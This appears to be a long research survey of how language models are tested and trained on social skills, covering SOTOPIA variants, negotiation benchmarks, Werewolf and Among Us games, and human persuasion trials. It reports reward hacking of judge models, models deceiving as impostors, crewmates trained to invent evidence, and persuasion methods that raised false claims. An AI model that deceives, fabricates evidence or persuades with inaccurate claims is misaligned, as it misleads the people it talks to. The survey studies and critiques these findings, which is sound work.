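Yu and colleagues argue that their model did not engage in reward hacking, because its advantage held with five judge models and five partners, and human raters also saw an improvement. The human scores partly support this. The full method beat SOTOPIA-π by 0.97 points when scored by the judge and by 0.48 when scored by people, so human raters saw about half of the measured gain. But adding rewards for relationship and knowledge raised the judge's score by 0.60 points and the human score by only 0.09. Agreement among five judge models is weak evidence against reward hacking, since language models may overvalue the same things.

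### One model in every role

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) went back to a single reward at the end of the conversation. They trained a model by self-play, having it play every participant. All participants speak at once on each turn and see each other's words on the next.

The training algorithm spreads the final reward over a long conversation by first estimating how much each turn improved the expected final result. It then uses that estimate as the turn's reward and divides the credit among the turn's tokens.

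Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B through self-play on SOTOPIA, which has two speakers per conversation, and used GPT-5 as the judge. They then had the trained model talk to its untrained version in 100 conversations, and did the same with a model trained by SOTOPIA-RL. The self-play model scored moderately higher on the dimensions used in training, and its lead was larger on qualities the reward didn't measure directly, especially seeking compromise. In one scenario, a seller wanted $2.00 a pound for apples and the buyer wanted to pay $1.50. The model offered $1.80 for a bulk order and promised to arrange delivery.

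The judge gave partial credit for goals and extra points for a better relationship, so the reward already favoured the compromise that the researchers present as cooperation emerging from competing goals. The comparison with SOTOPIA-RL is also uneven, because GPT-5 both supplied the self-play model's rewards and judged the test, whereas the SOTOPIA-RL model had learned from GPT-4o's ratings. Without scores from human raters, it is hard to know how much of the self-play model's lead people would notice.

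The group conversations came from Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others try to vote them out. A smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, played all the roles. The reward depended on which team won and was lower for players eliminated early, so it didn't rely on a judge's opinion. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

Because one team always wins, the objective reward goes to that team's players even if everyone talks nonsense. The models repeated the game's instructions and mixed languages. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues first trained the model on games between human experts, then had GPT-5 check every utterance and cancel the reward for bad ones. They also stopped training when the problem became severe. Training failed without such measures, which weakens the paper's claim that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision.

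Self-play can also produce habits that work only with copies of the same agent, as the Diplomacy agents showed. The SOTOPIA test used a different partner from the one in training, but that partner was an untrained version of the same model and so was still similar to the trained one.

### Forty episodes with the same person

A SOTOPIA conversation lasts at most 20 turns, and nothing carries over to the next one. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) links 40 episodes between the same two characters to test social and long-horizon ability together. In some episodes, one character asks the other to donate to a charity. A character who has already donated may be less willing to give again, so the task gets harder.

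The models first received full transcripts of all their earlier episodes. Goal completion and believability declined over the series for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, with GPT-4o declining most. Models confused their own character with the other one, or pursued a goal from an earlier episode. People scored high throughout.

Goel and Zhu then replaced each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words covering what had happened, which negotiating techniques had worked and what the character had learned about the other character. With the summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 got nearly perfect scores throughout, and Llama 3.1's scores declined much less. This suggests that the original decline came more from the amount of text the models had to process than from an inability to deal with people.

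But most of these episodes could be played well without remembering anything, so the researchers wrote five scenarios that depended on earlier events. All the models' goal scores dropped sharply, even with summaries, while people's did not. Five scenarios is a small sample. A summary may also have left out the fact a model needed, so the result doesn't show whether the models lacked the right memory or had it and failed to use it.

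The judge, GPT-4, also overrated believability in later episodes, so Goel and Zhu gave it a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or continuing to chat after both characters had achieved their goals. Each fault takes 5 points off a score out of 10, which makes the decline in believability look steeper than it would on the original scale. The judge remained lenient even with the checklist. A human checker reviewed 50 conversations in which GPT-4 found that a character had not simply recited its private goal, and disagreed about 17.

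### Checking answers against a script

Other tests rely less on a judge by including questions with known answers. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,225 scenarios built from film and television scripts, many with several characters who each have more than one goal. After the conversation, the character, the other participants and outside models all judge whether each goal was achieved. The character also answers multiple-choice questions about what the others were hiding. Models had trouble with complex situations, and even GPT-4o had room for improvement in working out private information.

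*SOCIALEVAL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 153 branching stories written by screenwriters instead of free conversation. The model chooses what the main character says, and each choice leads to a different next scene. In one story, bullies corner a boy in a school toilet. He gets away for the moment if he begs and hands over his money, but they beat him if he threatens to call a teacher. Later choices determine whether he escapes the bullying for good.

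The outcome score is the share of stories in which the model reaches an ending that achieves the character's goal. A separate process score comes from 2,493 questions about which line shows a particular skill, such as persuasion or staying calm. Models did worse than people on both scores. They also tended to choose kind and positive behaviour even where it led to failure.

Scoring a choice against a script is quick and consistent, and a model can't raise its score by writing in a style the judge likes. However, the screenwriters decide what works, so a model that chooses the threat may lose even if it's reasonable to expect the threat to scare the bullies off. The test is also easier than one in which the model has to write its own lines.

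### Negotiating for someone else

In SOTOPIA, a character can score well by compromising. But when an agent acts for a user, a compromise may cost the user money. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, measures how much of the available value the agent gets for its user. The agent buys a product in one task and arranges a meeting in the other. Both sides have private preferences, and the other side always makes the first proposal.

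For a purchase, the outcome score is

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $90 scores 0.25. For meetings, the score depends on how much the user likes the agreed time compared with the other times when both people are free. A second score, due diligence, is the share of decisions that match those of a simple program that gathers the relevant information, opens with the best proposal for the user and concedes only when better options have run out. This score helps distinguish a skilled agent from one that accepted the first offer and was lucky.

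Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each negotiating against Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly every negotiation ended in an agreement, but all four models scored close to zero on the purchases. GPT-4.1 had both a poor outcome and poor diligence in 95% of purchases. In about 90% of purchases, the other three models negotiated diligently but still got a poor outcome.

The agents in E-Commerce Bench did much better, but they could capture about half of the amount available by accepting a supplier's first offer. In Microsoft's test, the first offer is always above the buyer's limit, so an agent has to bargain to get above zero. It would help to know what Microsoft's reference program scores with the same seller. If it also scores near zero, the seller is hard to bargain with, and diligence by that definition isn't enough.

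The models did better at arranging meetings. Gemini 3 Flash had both a good outcome and good diligence (scores of at least 0.5) in 90% of these tasks. Microsoft also reports that the average outcome score was below 0.5. Both figures can be true of Gemini 3 Flash only if most of its good outcomes scored barely above 0.5, or if the figures come from different prompts. Explicit instructions to consult every source and push for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases, but hardly helped GPT-4.1.

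Getting the most from every negotiation isn't always in the user's interest. Microsoft notes that pressing a senior executive for a slightly better meeting time may damage a relationship that matters more than the time slot. Unlike Microsoft's outcome score, SOTOPIA's scoring gives credit for preserving a relationship.

Microsoft also tested the agents against counterparties that set out to manipulate them. Some applied pressure or probed for private information, and others used odd tactics that the agents were unlikely to have seen before. The three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with these counterparties when arranging a meeting, but refused more often when buying something. Microsoft suggests that hostile intent is harder to recognise in a social request than in a sale. The same three models agreed to much worse meeting times than they had with ordinary counterparties.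 Manipulation made little difference to the outcome of purchases, because the agents had been getting almost nothing for their users even from ordinary counterparties.

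## Social deduction games

In a social deduction game, a few players secretly work against the rest. The hidden players in Werewolf or Among Us have to deceive the others, whereas Cicero could win at Diplomacy without lying much. The program that runs these games stores everyone's role and can check every vote, so they don't need a judge model.

### How hidden roles produce a score

*WOLF* (2025) uses a common version of Werewolf with eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a doctor. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim, the doctor protects one player and the seer learns one player's role. By day, the survivors talk and vote on whom to exile. The villagers' side wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors.

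In Among Us, players also move around a spaceship. Crewmates do small jobs, while impostors pretend to work and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. Anyone who finds a body can call a meeting, where the players talk and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by ejecting every impostor or finishing their jobs. They can compare what a player says with what they saw that player do, which is rarely possible in Werewolf.

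A win rate is objective, but it depends on a player's role and teammates as well as skill. If werewolves won 60% of all games, a model that often drew that role would look better than it was. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates each model's skill separately for each role, using about 31,000 games of Werewolf between leading models.

### SocialGrid and its planning aid

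A model may also lose at Among Us because it can't find its way around the ship. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the game that separates this problem from social reasoning. Agents move through rooms on a grid and see only the cells around them. A crewmate completes a task by standing in front of it and repeating an action 3, 8 or 13 times. Agents vote at regular intervals and when someone reports a body, but there is no discussion, so crewmates have to judge each other by their movements.

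The optional planning aid computes the shortest path to a goal and puts the best next action in the agent's prompt. Shindo and colleagues first tested the aid in games without impostors, using eight open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. Without the aid, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, completed about half of its tasks and scored below 60% on reaching them. All the models improved with the aid, and GPT-OSS-120B completed every task.

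Six models then played in a league with the aid switched on. In each match, one model controlled five crewmates and another controlled two impostors. The table gives results on the smaller of two maps. Under the Elo system, GPT-OSS-120B's 160-point lead means its odds of winning as the crew are about 2.5 times those of the runner-up.

| Model | Crew rating | Wins as crew | Wins as impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
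| GPT-OSS-120B | 1441 | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1281 | 7.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 1246 | 5.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1238 | 5.5% | 97.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-14B | 1218 | 2.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1168 | 1.1% | 93.3% |

Crewmates voted for an impostor 29.9% of the time on average, and no model did much better than chance. At the start of a game, a crewmate voting at random among the six other players would pick one of the two impostors 33% of the time. Chance rises to 40% after one crewmate dies and 50% after two, so the models may have done worse than a comparison with 33% suggests. In a separate analysis of 64,184 votes, the paper gives overall accuracies of 40% and 43% in different places, both within the range of chance. Quadrupling the number of rooms made tasks harder but hardly changed voting accuracy, so poor navigation doesn't explain the bad votes.

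About 63% of votes relied on weak cues such as "erratic" movement. In 47% of votes, the crewmate gave at least one impostor a trust score of 0.7 or more out of 1. But crewmates who see little and can't talk may have no better evidence. Shindo and colleagues don't report how often a person or an ideal reasoner would identify the impostors from the same observations, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from poor reasoning.

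The win rates are even harder to interpret. Shindo and colleagues attribute the impostors' dominance to crewmates' weak navigation, even though the planning aid was turned on. They also acknowledge that settings such as the waiting time between kills may favour impostors, who can use the aid to reach their victims.

### Do closed models detect lies better?

SocialGrid tested only open models, and its authors set reasoning to low for GPT-OSS-120B and turned it off for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Closed models have played a much smaller game. In Mini-Mafia, which Costa and Vicente (2025) introduced in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, one mafioso, one detective and one villager remain after the first night. The detective knows who the mafioso is, and each tries to convince the villager, whose vote normally decides the game. The mafioso's probability p of winning follows

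ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If the detective is one point better, the mafioso wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. If v is zero, the villager might as well toss a coin.

Costa and Vicente estimated these skills for ten models from 14,000 games. As villager, xAI's small Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. In one game, Claude wrote that it was leaning toward believing the detective and then voted to arrest her.

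Some closed models can therefore detect a liar well above chance, at least when a truthful witness is also speaking. This task is easier than SocialGrid's, where nobody tells the crewmates anything. The models date from 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Deceiving and detecting in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, gave 18 open and closed models separate ratings for deceiving and detecting. They ran 2,054 text-based games with five crewmates and two impostors, gave the models only the rules, and let them talk at meetings. An impostor with rating R, facing crewmates with an average rating of C, has an expected chance of winning of

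E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, an impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. For an impostor rated 1600 against a crew averaging 1500, E is 0.64, so it gains about 12 points for winning and loses about 20 for losing. Crewmates get a detection rating in a similar way.

Models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the others. As crewmates, they were only about as good as smaller models without this training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detecting it. *The Traitors*, a simulation with three models and ten runs for each, found a similar pattern. GPT-4o deceived others better than weaker models did but was also easier to fool.

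The ratings may exaggerate this difference. Each impostor is half of its team and each crewmate only a fifth, so a model's skill affects the result less when it plays as a crewmate. Detection ratings would therefore be closer together even if models differed as much at detecting as at deceiving. Crewmates can also win by finishing tasks, and impostors win if time runs out, so both ratings partly measure planning. The study also did not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and the models it did compare differ in size, age and developer.

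A model can earn a high deception rating without telling many lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso count a true remark as deceptive if its purpose is to mislead, for example by changing the subject. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that earlier work on text-only games found that impostors rely on equivocation rather than outright lies. The ratings measure a model's ability to deceive, not its tendency to, since the rules require impostors to deceive.

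Deception may be easier to detect from a model's internal activity than from what it says. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on the activations of Phi-4, an open Microsoft model. Given one deceptive and one honest output, the classifiers gave the deceptive one the higher deception score more than 95% of the time. The classifiers may partly have been detecting that the model had been told it was an impostor, which wouldn't help with a model that deceives without being given such a role.

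### Training crewmates to listen and speak

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. The model learned little about conversation from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded finishing tasks and winning. A crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, and, as in SOTOPIA, the final result doesn't show which remarks helped.

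Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals. Before the discussion and after every message, the software asks each living crewmate whom they would vote for. The listening signal trains the model to give the true impostor a higher probability, by lowering −log p. The speaking signal rewards a crewmate for the change its message causes in

B = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where each p is the probability that one living crewmate gives to the true impostor. Suppose three crewmates start at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If a message moves them to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, B rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6.

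The untrained model won less than 20% of games as the crew. Training with both signals doubled the win rate achieved with reinforcement learning alone, and most of that gain came from listening. Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors with the speaking reward reversed, alternating between the two sides. The crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run.

Training on the listening signal alone raised accuracy from 20% to 62%, and from 22% to 65% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing at random among four other players would give 25%. As in SocialGrid, model size mattered little, but training on the right answers helped a lot. This weakens Shindo and colleagues' suggestion that reliable social reasoning may need a fundamentally new approach. However, players in the listening-only training games moved at random, so impostors probably killed in front of witnesses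 more often than a competent player would.

SocialGrid trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which barely improved it. This is weak evidence against training as a way to improve social reasoning, because the model was alone on a small map and the experiment tested navigation rather than social reasoning.

The speaking reward is also flawed because it depends on whether the other players suspect the impostor, not on whether the message is true. The trained crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the impostor, and the reward encouraged this whenever it worked.

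### Cooperation over longer runs

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has no traitor and tests whether agents can work together on longer tasks. It contains 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game, with limits of 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, a lumberjack cuts logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard needs five sticks and a bead to make a staff. Agents can't see each other's observations or plans, so they have to coordinate by chat. Each tool carries out a whole action, such as walking to a tree and cutting it down, so that poor control of the game affects the score less. A program checks whether the team succeeded.

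Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek-R1-70B 20%. Sending more messages didn't guarantee success, since GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many per task as Gemini. The next table shows how Gemini did under other conditions.

| Setting | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Human-written plan, no messages | 17.6% |
| No messages | 22.9% |
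| One agent with every role | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% |
| Team with a coordinator who sees all messages | 60.0% |

Messages clearly helped, but the smaller differences are uncertain. Most of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, not 100 (5.7% is 2 of 35). They probably come from the 35-task subset that Shu and colleagues used elsewhere, on which the ordinary team scored 54.3%. If so, the coordinator gained only two tasks. The single agent also had fewer actions per round than a team, so its low score alone doesn't show that the tasks need several agents.

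Shu and colleagues also measured the share of actions that contributed to success, using a language model to trace which actions made later ones possible. Failed tasks counted as zero. Gemini's average was 32%, which they describe as massive inefficiency, but the average is low mostly because Gemini failed nearly half the tasks. On the tasks it completed, 61% of its actions contributed.

The agents' messages give more direct evidence of social difficulties. Of 61 communication errors, 23 were outdated or redundant messages, such as asking whether the wizard had the sticks after the wizard had made the staff. Another ten confused the agents' roles. The agents had no reason to deceive each other, but they lost track of what their teammates had done or needed.

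### Winning through other models' habits

At first, the crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues learned to win almost every game without any deduction. In some runs, they all stayed silent in discussions and voted out the only player who spoke, the impostor. In others, they waited together in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. Like DORA's conventions in Diplomacy, these strategies depend on teammates who share them, and they fail once the impostor recognises them. Sarkar and colleagues prevented them by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed during training, so that the others had to work with a partner who hadn't learned the strategy.

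Naming a player still made the others more likely to vote against that player, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder still tended to support whatever someone else claimed. Impostors learned to accuse a crewmate in return, which sometimes worked. In Mini-Mafia, detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, and players called Bob did 2.2 points better than players called Diana. Randomizing names and speaking order can balance out such effects in a test, but a model trained to win could still learn to exploit them.

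Exploiting habits is also part of social skill, since a good human liar relies on what people tend to believe. The skill is more general if it works on players with different habits. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's ratings are better evidence of general skill than a win over one fixed opponent, because they come from games among 18 models. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates also held up against impostors trained to beat them. But the players in both studies were language models, which may be gullible in similar ways. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso hope to run trials with people, which could show whether the best model impostors can also fool humans.

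## Persuasion measured on human participants

Persuasion trials test models on people instead of the language-model opponents used in social deduction games. A model argues for a position in a conversation with a volunteer, and the score is how far the volunteer's opinion moves. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with UK adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned people to models that differed in size, training and instructions, which allows an unusually direct comparison of training methods on a social ability. The participant count usually given, 76,977, is the sum across the three experiments, but many people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 different participants.

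### How the trial measures an effect

Each participant reads a policy proposal, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that they support it, that it is a bad idea and that it would have good consequences. The researchers subtract the second rating from 100 and average the three. Ratings of 40, 70 and 35 become 40, 30 and 35, which gives an attitude score of 35.

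The participant then talks for two to ten turns with a model that has instructions to argue for the policy, and answers the same questions again. People in the control group talk with a model about something non-political, such as cats or dogs. The researchers fit

final attitude = a + b × initial attitude + E × T

where T is 1 for people the model tried to persuade and 0 for the control group. E is the persuasive effect. If two groups start with the same average and finish at 68 and 60, E is 8 percentage points. The control group accounts for any change that comes from answering the questions twice or from chatting with an AI at all.

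A percentage point is one point on the attitude scale, not 1% of the participants. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that a fifth of people moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. An 8-point shift from 46 to 54 turns a mild opponent into a mild supporter, but someone who moves from 20 to 28 is still firmly opposed.

### Model size and persuasion training

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same ordinary chat training to ten open models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The smallest moved attitudes by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.8 points.

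Among models that companies had trained further with their own methods, size made no reliable difference to persuasion. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. Across all conditions, the newer version's effect was 3.5 points larger, which exceeds the 3.2-point gain that the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. This comparison shows that further training matters, but it can't show which part of that training made the difference because OpenAI's methods aren't public.

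The researchers also tried two methods for making models more persuasive. For supervised fine-tuning, they predicted each person's final attitude from their initial attitude, the issue and their background, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final attitude exceeded the prediction by the most. They then trained two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of these conversations.

The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, partway through a conversation, how persuasive it would be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. The persuading model's weights stayed the same, so this was selection rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers did not fine-tune the closed models for persuasion. The table gives effects in percentage points.

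| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

For the Llama models, the reward model added 2.3 points on average. Fine-tuning added 0.3, which could be chance, and neither method appeared to change the effect of the other. Fine-tuning may have failed because one person's change of mind is a noisy measure of a conversation's quality, so many of the chosen examples were probably ordinary. For the companies' models, the reward model added only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from.

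The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Kobi Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. Llama-8B matched the persuasiveness of the August 2024 GPT-4o, but only when a specially trained GPT-4o chose its replies. The whole system was not small, and the trial didn't test whether a small reward model would be enough.

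### Prompts and personal information

Each model also received one of eight sets of instructions at random. Telling it to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be persuasive. Debating techniques and a free mixture of strategies each added a little over a point. Storytelling made no difference. Appealing to the person's moral values lowered the effect by 0.8 points, and deep canvassing, which means drawing out someone's views before arguing, lowered it by 1.5. These techniques may still work for human campaigners, since people may find an AI less convincing as a sympathetic listener.

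The instructions interacted with the model. Asking for facts helped GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o.

Information about the participant helped much less. Some models received the participant's initial attitude and written reasons, and in later experiments also their age, education, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. With the Llama models, personal information added about 0.9 points when the reward model could use it and almost nothing otherwise. The closed models in the third experiment did not show this pattern.

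*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation decisive. It cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without that information. Both the persuader and the information differed, so the comparison can't show how much personalisation contributed.

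### More claims, more of them false

The most persuasive conditions mostly involved a large number of checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The 81% of claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. The next table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

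| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model, closed models (third experiment) | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama-405B to invent facts | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The abstract describes a systematic trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy, but there are exceptions. The 0.3-point fall for closed models could be chance, and larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones. False claims also don't seem to cause the persuasion. Llama-405B made more of them when told to invent facts, but it was no more persuasive than with ordinary instructions to use facts. More likely, a model asked for a lot of evidence soon runs out of facts it can state accurately.

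Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with the automatic ones. All 198 came from the older GPT-4o, so the check provides little evidence of how well the automatic method scores messages from the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, whose accuracy fell sharply when they were told to use facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what someone could achieve by combining the methods. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

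### Attention, memory and action

Participants came from a website that pays people to take surveys. Weighting the results to match the age, sex and education of the UK population hardly changed them. Participants' attention is harder to correct for. They had to stay for only two turns but averaged seven over nine minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing about politics with a chatbot. The ranking of the methods may carry over to other settings better than the size of the effects.

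Much of the persuasive effect had faded a month later. On one set of issues, the effect of a conversation with the older GPT-4o fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, while the effect of reading a 200-word message from the same model fell from 6.1 points to 3.0. Conversation's lead over the message therefore shrank from 2.7 points to about 0.2.

Changing the attitudes people report may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and e-mail address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the models to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised the share who signed by 16.2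 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

Across the eight strategies, the correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was 0.18. With so few strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The researchers also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did, which is a reason to expect the two effects to differ. Nobody has tested whether the reward model from the 2025 trial would also produce more signatures.

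### Against paid experts

These results don't show whether a person would be more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with human advocates and measured an effect of 0.203 scale points for the chatbots and 0.135 for the humans. But the humans appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots could respond to what people wrote. In the 2025 trial, conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so the format alone could explain the chatbots' 50% advantage.

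In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AI and human persuaders the same format and didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Effects are again in percentage points of attitude.

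| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

As coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

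The AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when it had to write about as much as they did, and as slowly. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restriction cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from the amount of information it can supply than from a better understanding of the other person. The software also limited the humans, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers with a file of ready-made answers might come closer to the unrestricted AI's performance.

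The AI also did better when real money was involved. Participants who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, while those who talked with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. On political attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

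### People as the test environment

Opinions vary so much that detecting a small effect takes a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, a trial needs roughly

n = 16σ² / d²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of final attitudes after allowing for initial ones. The margins of error in the 2025 trial imply a σ of about 15. Detecting the reward model's 2.3 points then takes about 700 people per group, while detecting the 0.4 points from personal information takes more than 20,000.

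Participants in the expert trial earned £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation costs £2.80. At that rate, participants' time for the trial's 18,978 conversations would cost roughly £50,000, before paying any persuaders. Preparing the debaters for the first round cost about another £13,000. Most of the transcripts have to stay private because they contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Outsiders therefore can't easily check them.

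Measuring persuasion on human participants gives researchers a score that doesn't depend on a simulated partner or a judge model. In SOTOPIA, the judge model overstated the gains from training. In the 2025 trial, a model chose the replies, and researchers tested whether they worked on new participants.

Measuring persuasion on people doesn't ensure that the score rewards honest argument. In the expert trial, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. Training a model on this score alone would reward it for making more claims, with little incentive to check them.

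## How training methods compare across the cases

The persuasion trial applied two kinds of persuasion training to the same Llama models, so it could separate their effects. In most of the other cases, the training method changed along with the model, the data or the task. Some experiments outside these cases compare imitation and reinforcement learning more cleanly, though mostly on short problems that a program can check.

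### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of a task after training to see whether a model had learned more than its examples. In their card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. At test time, the prompt gives their values as 11, 12 and 13. For a hand of 2, 3, 4 and a queen, 3 × 10 − 4 − 2 is correct under the training rule. Under the new rule, replacing the 10 with 12 gives 30, so the model needs a different equation, such as 12 × 2 × (4 − 3).

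In the other task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It chooses compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly right" at test time. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task. They then gave one copy more supervised fine-tuning and another copy reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each. The table gives the percentage of hands solved for the card game and, for navigation under the changed rule, the percentage of correct steps.

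| Task | Change at test time | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face-card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Face-card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Relative directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Relative directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
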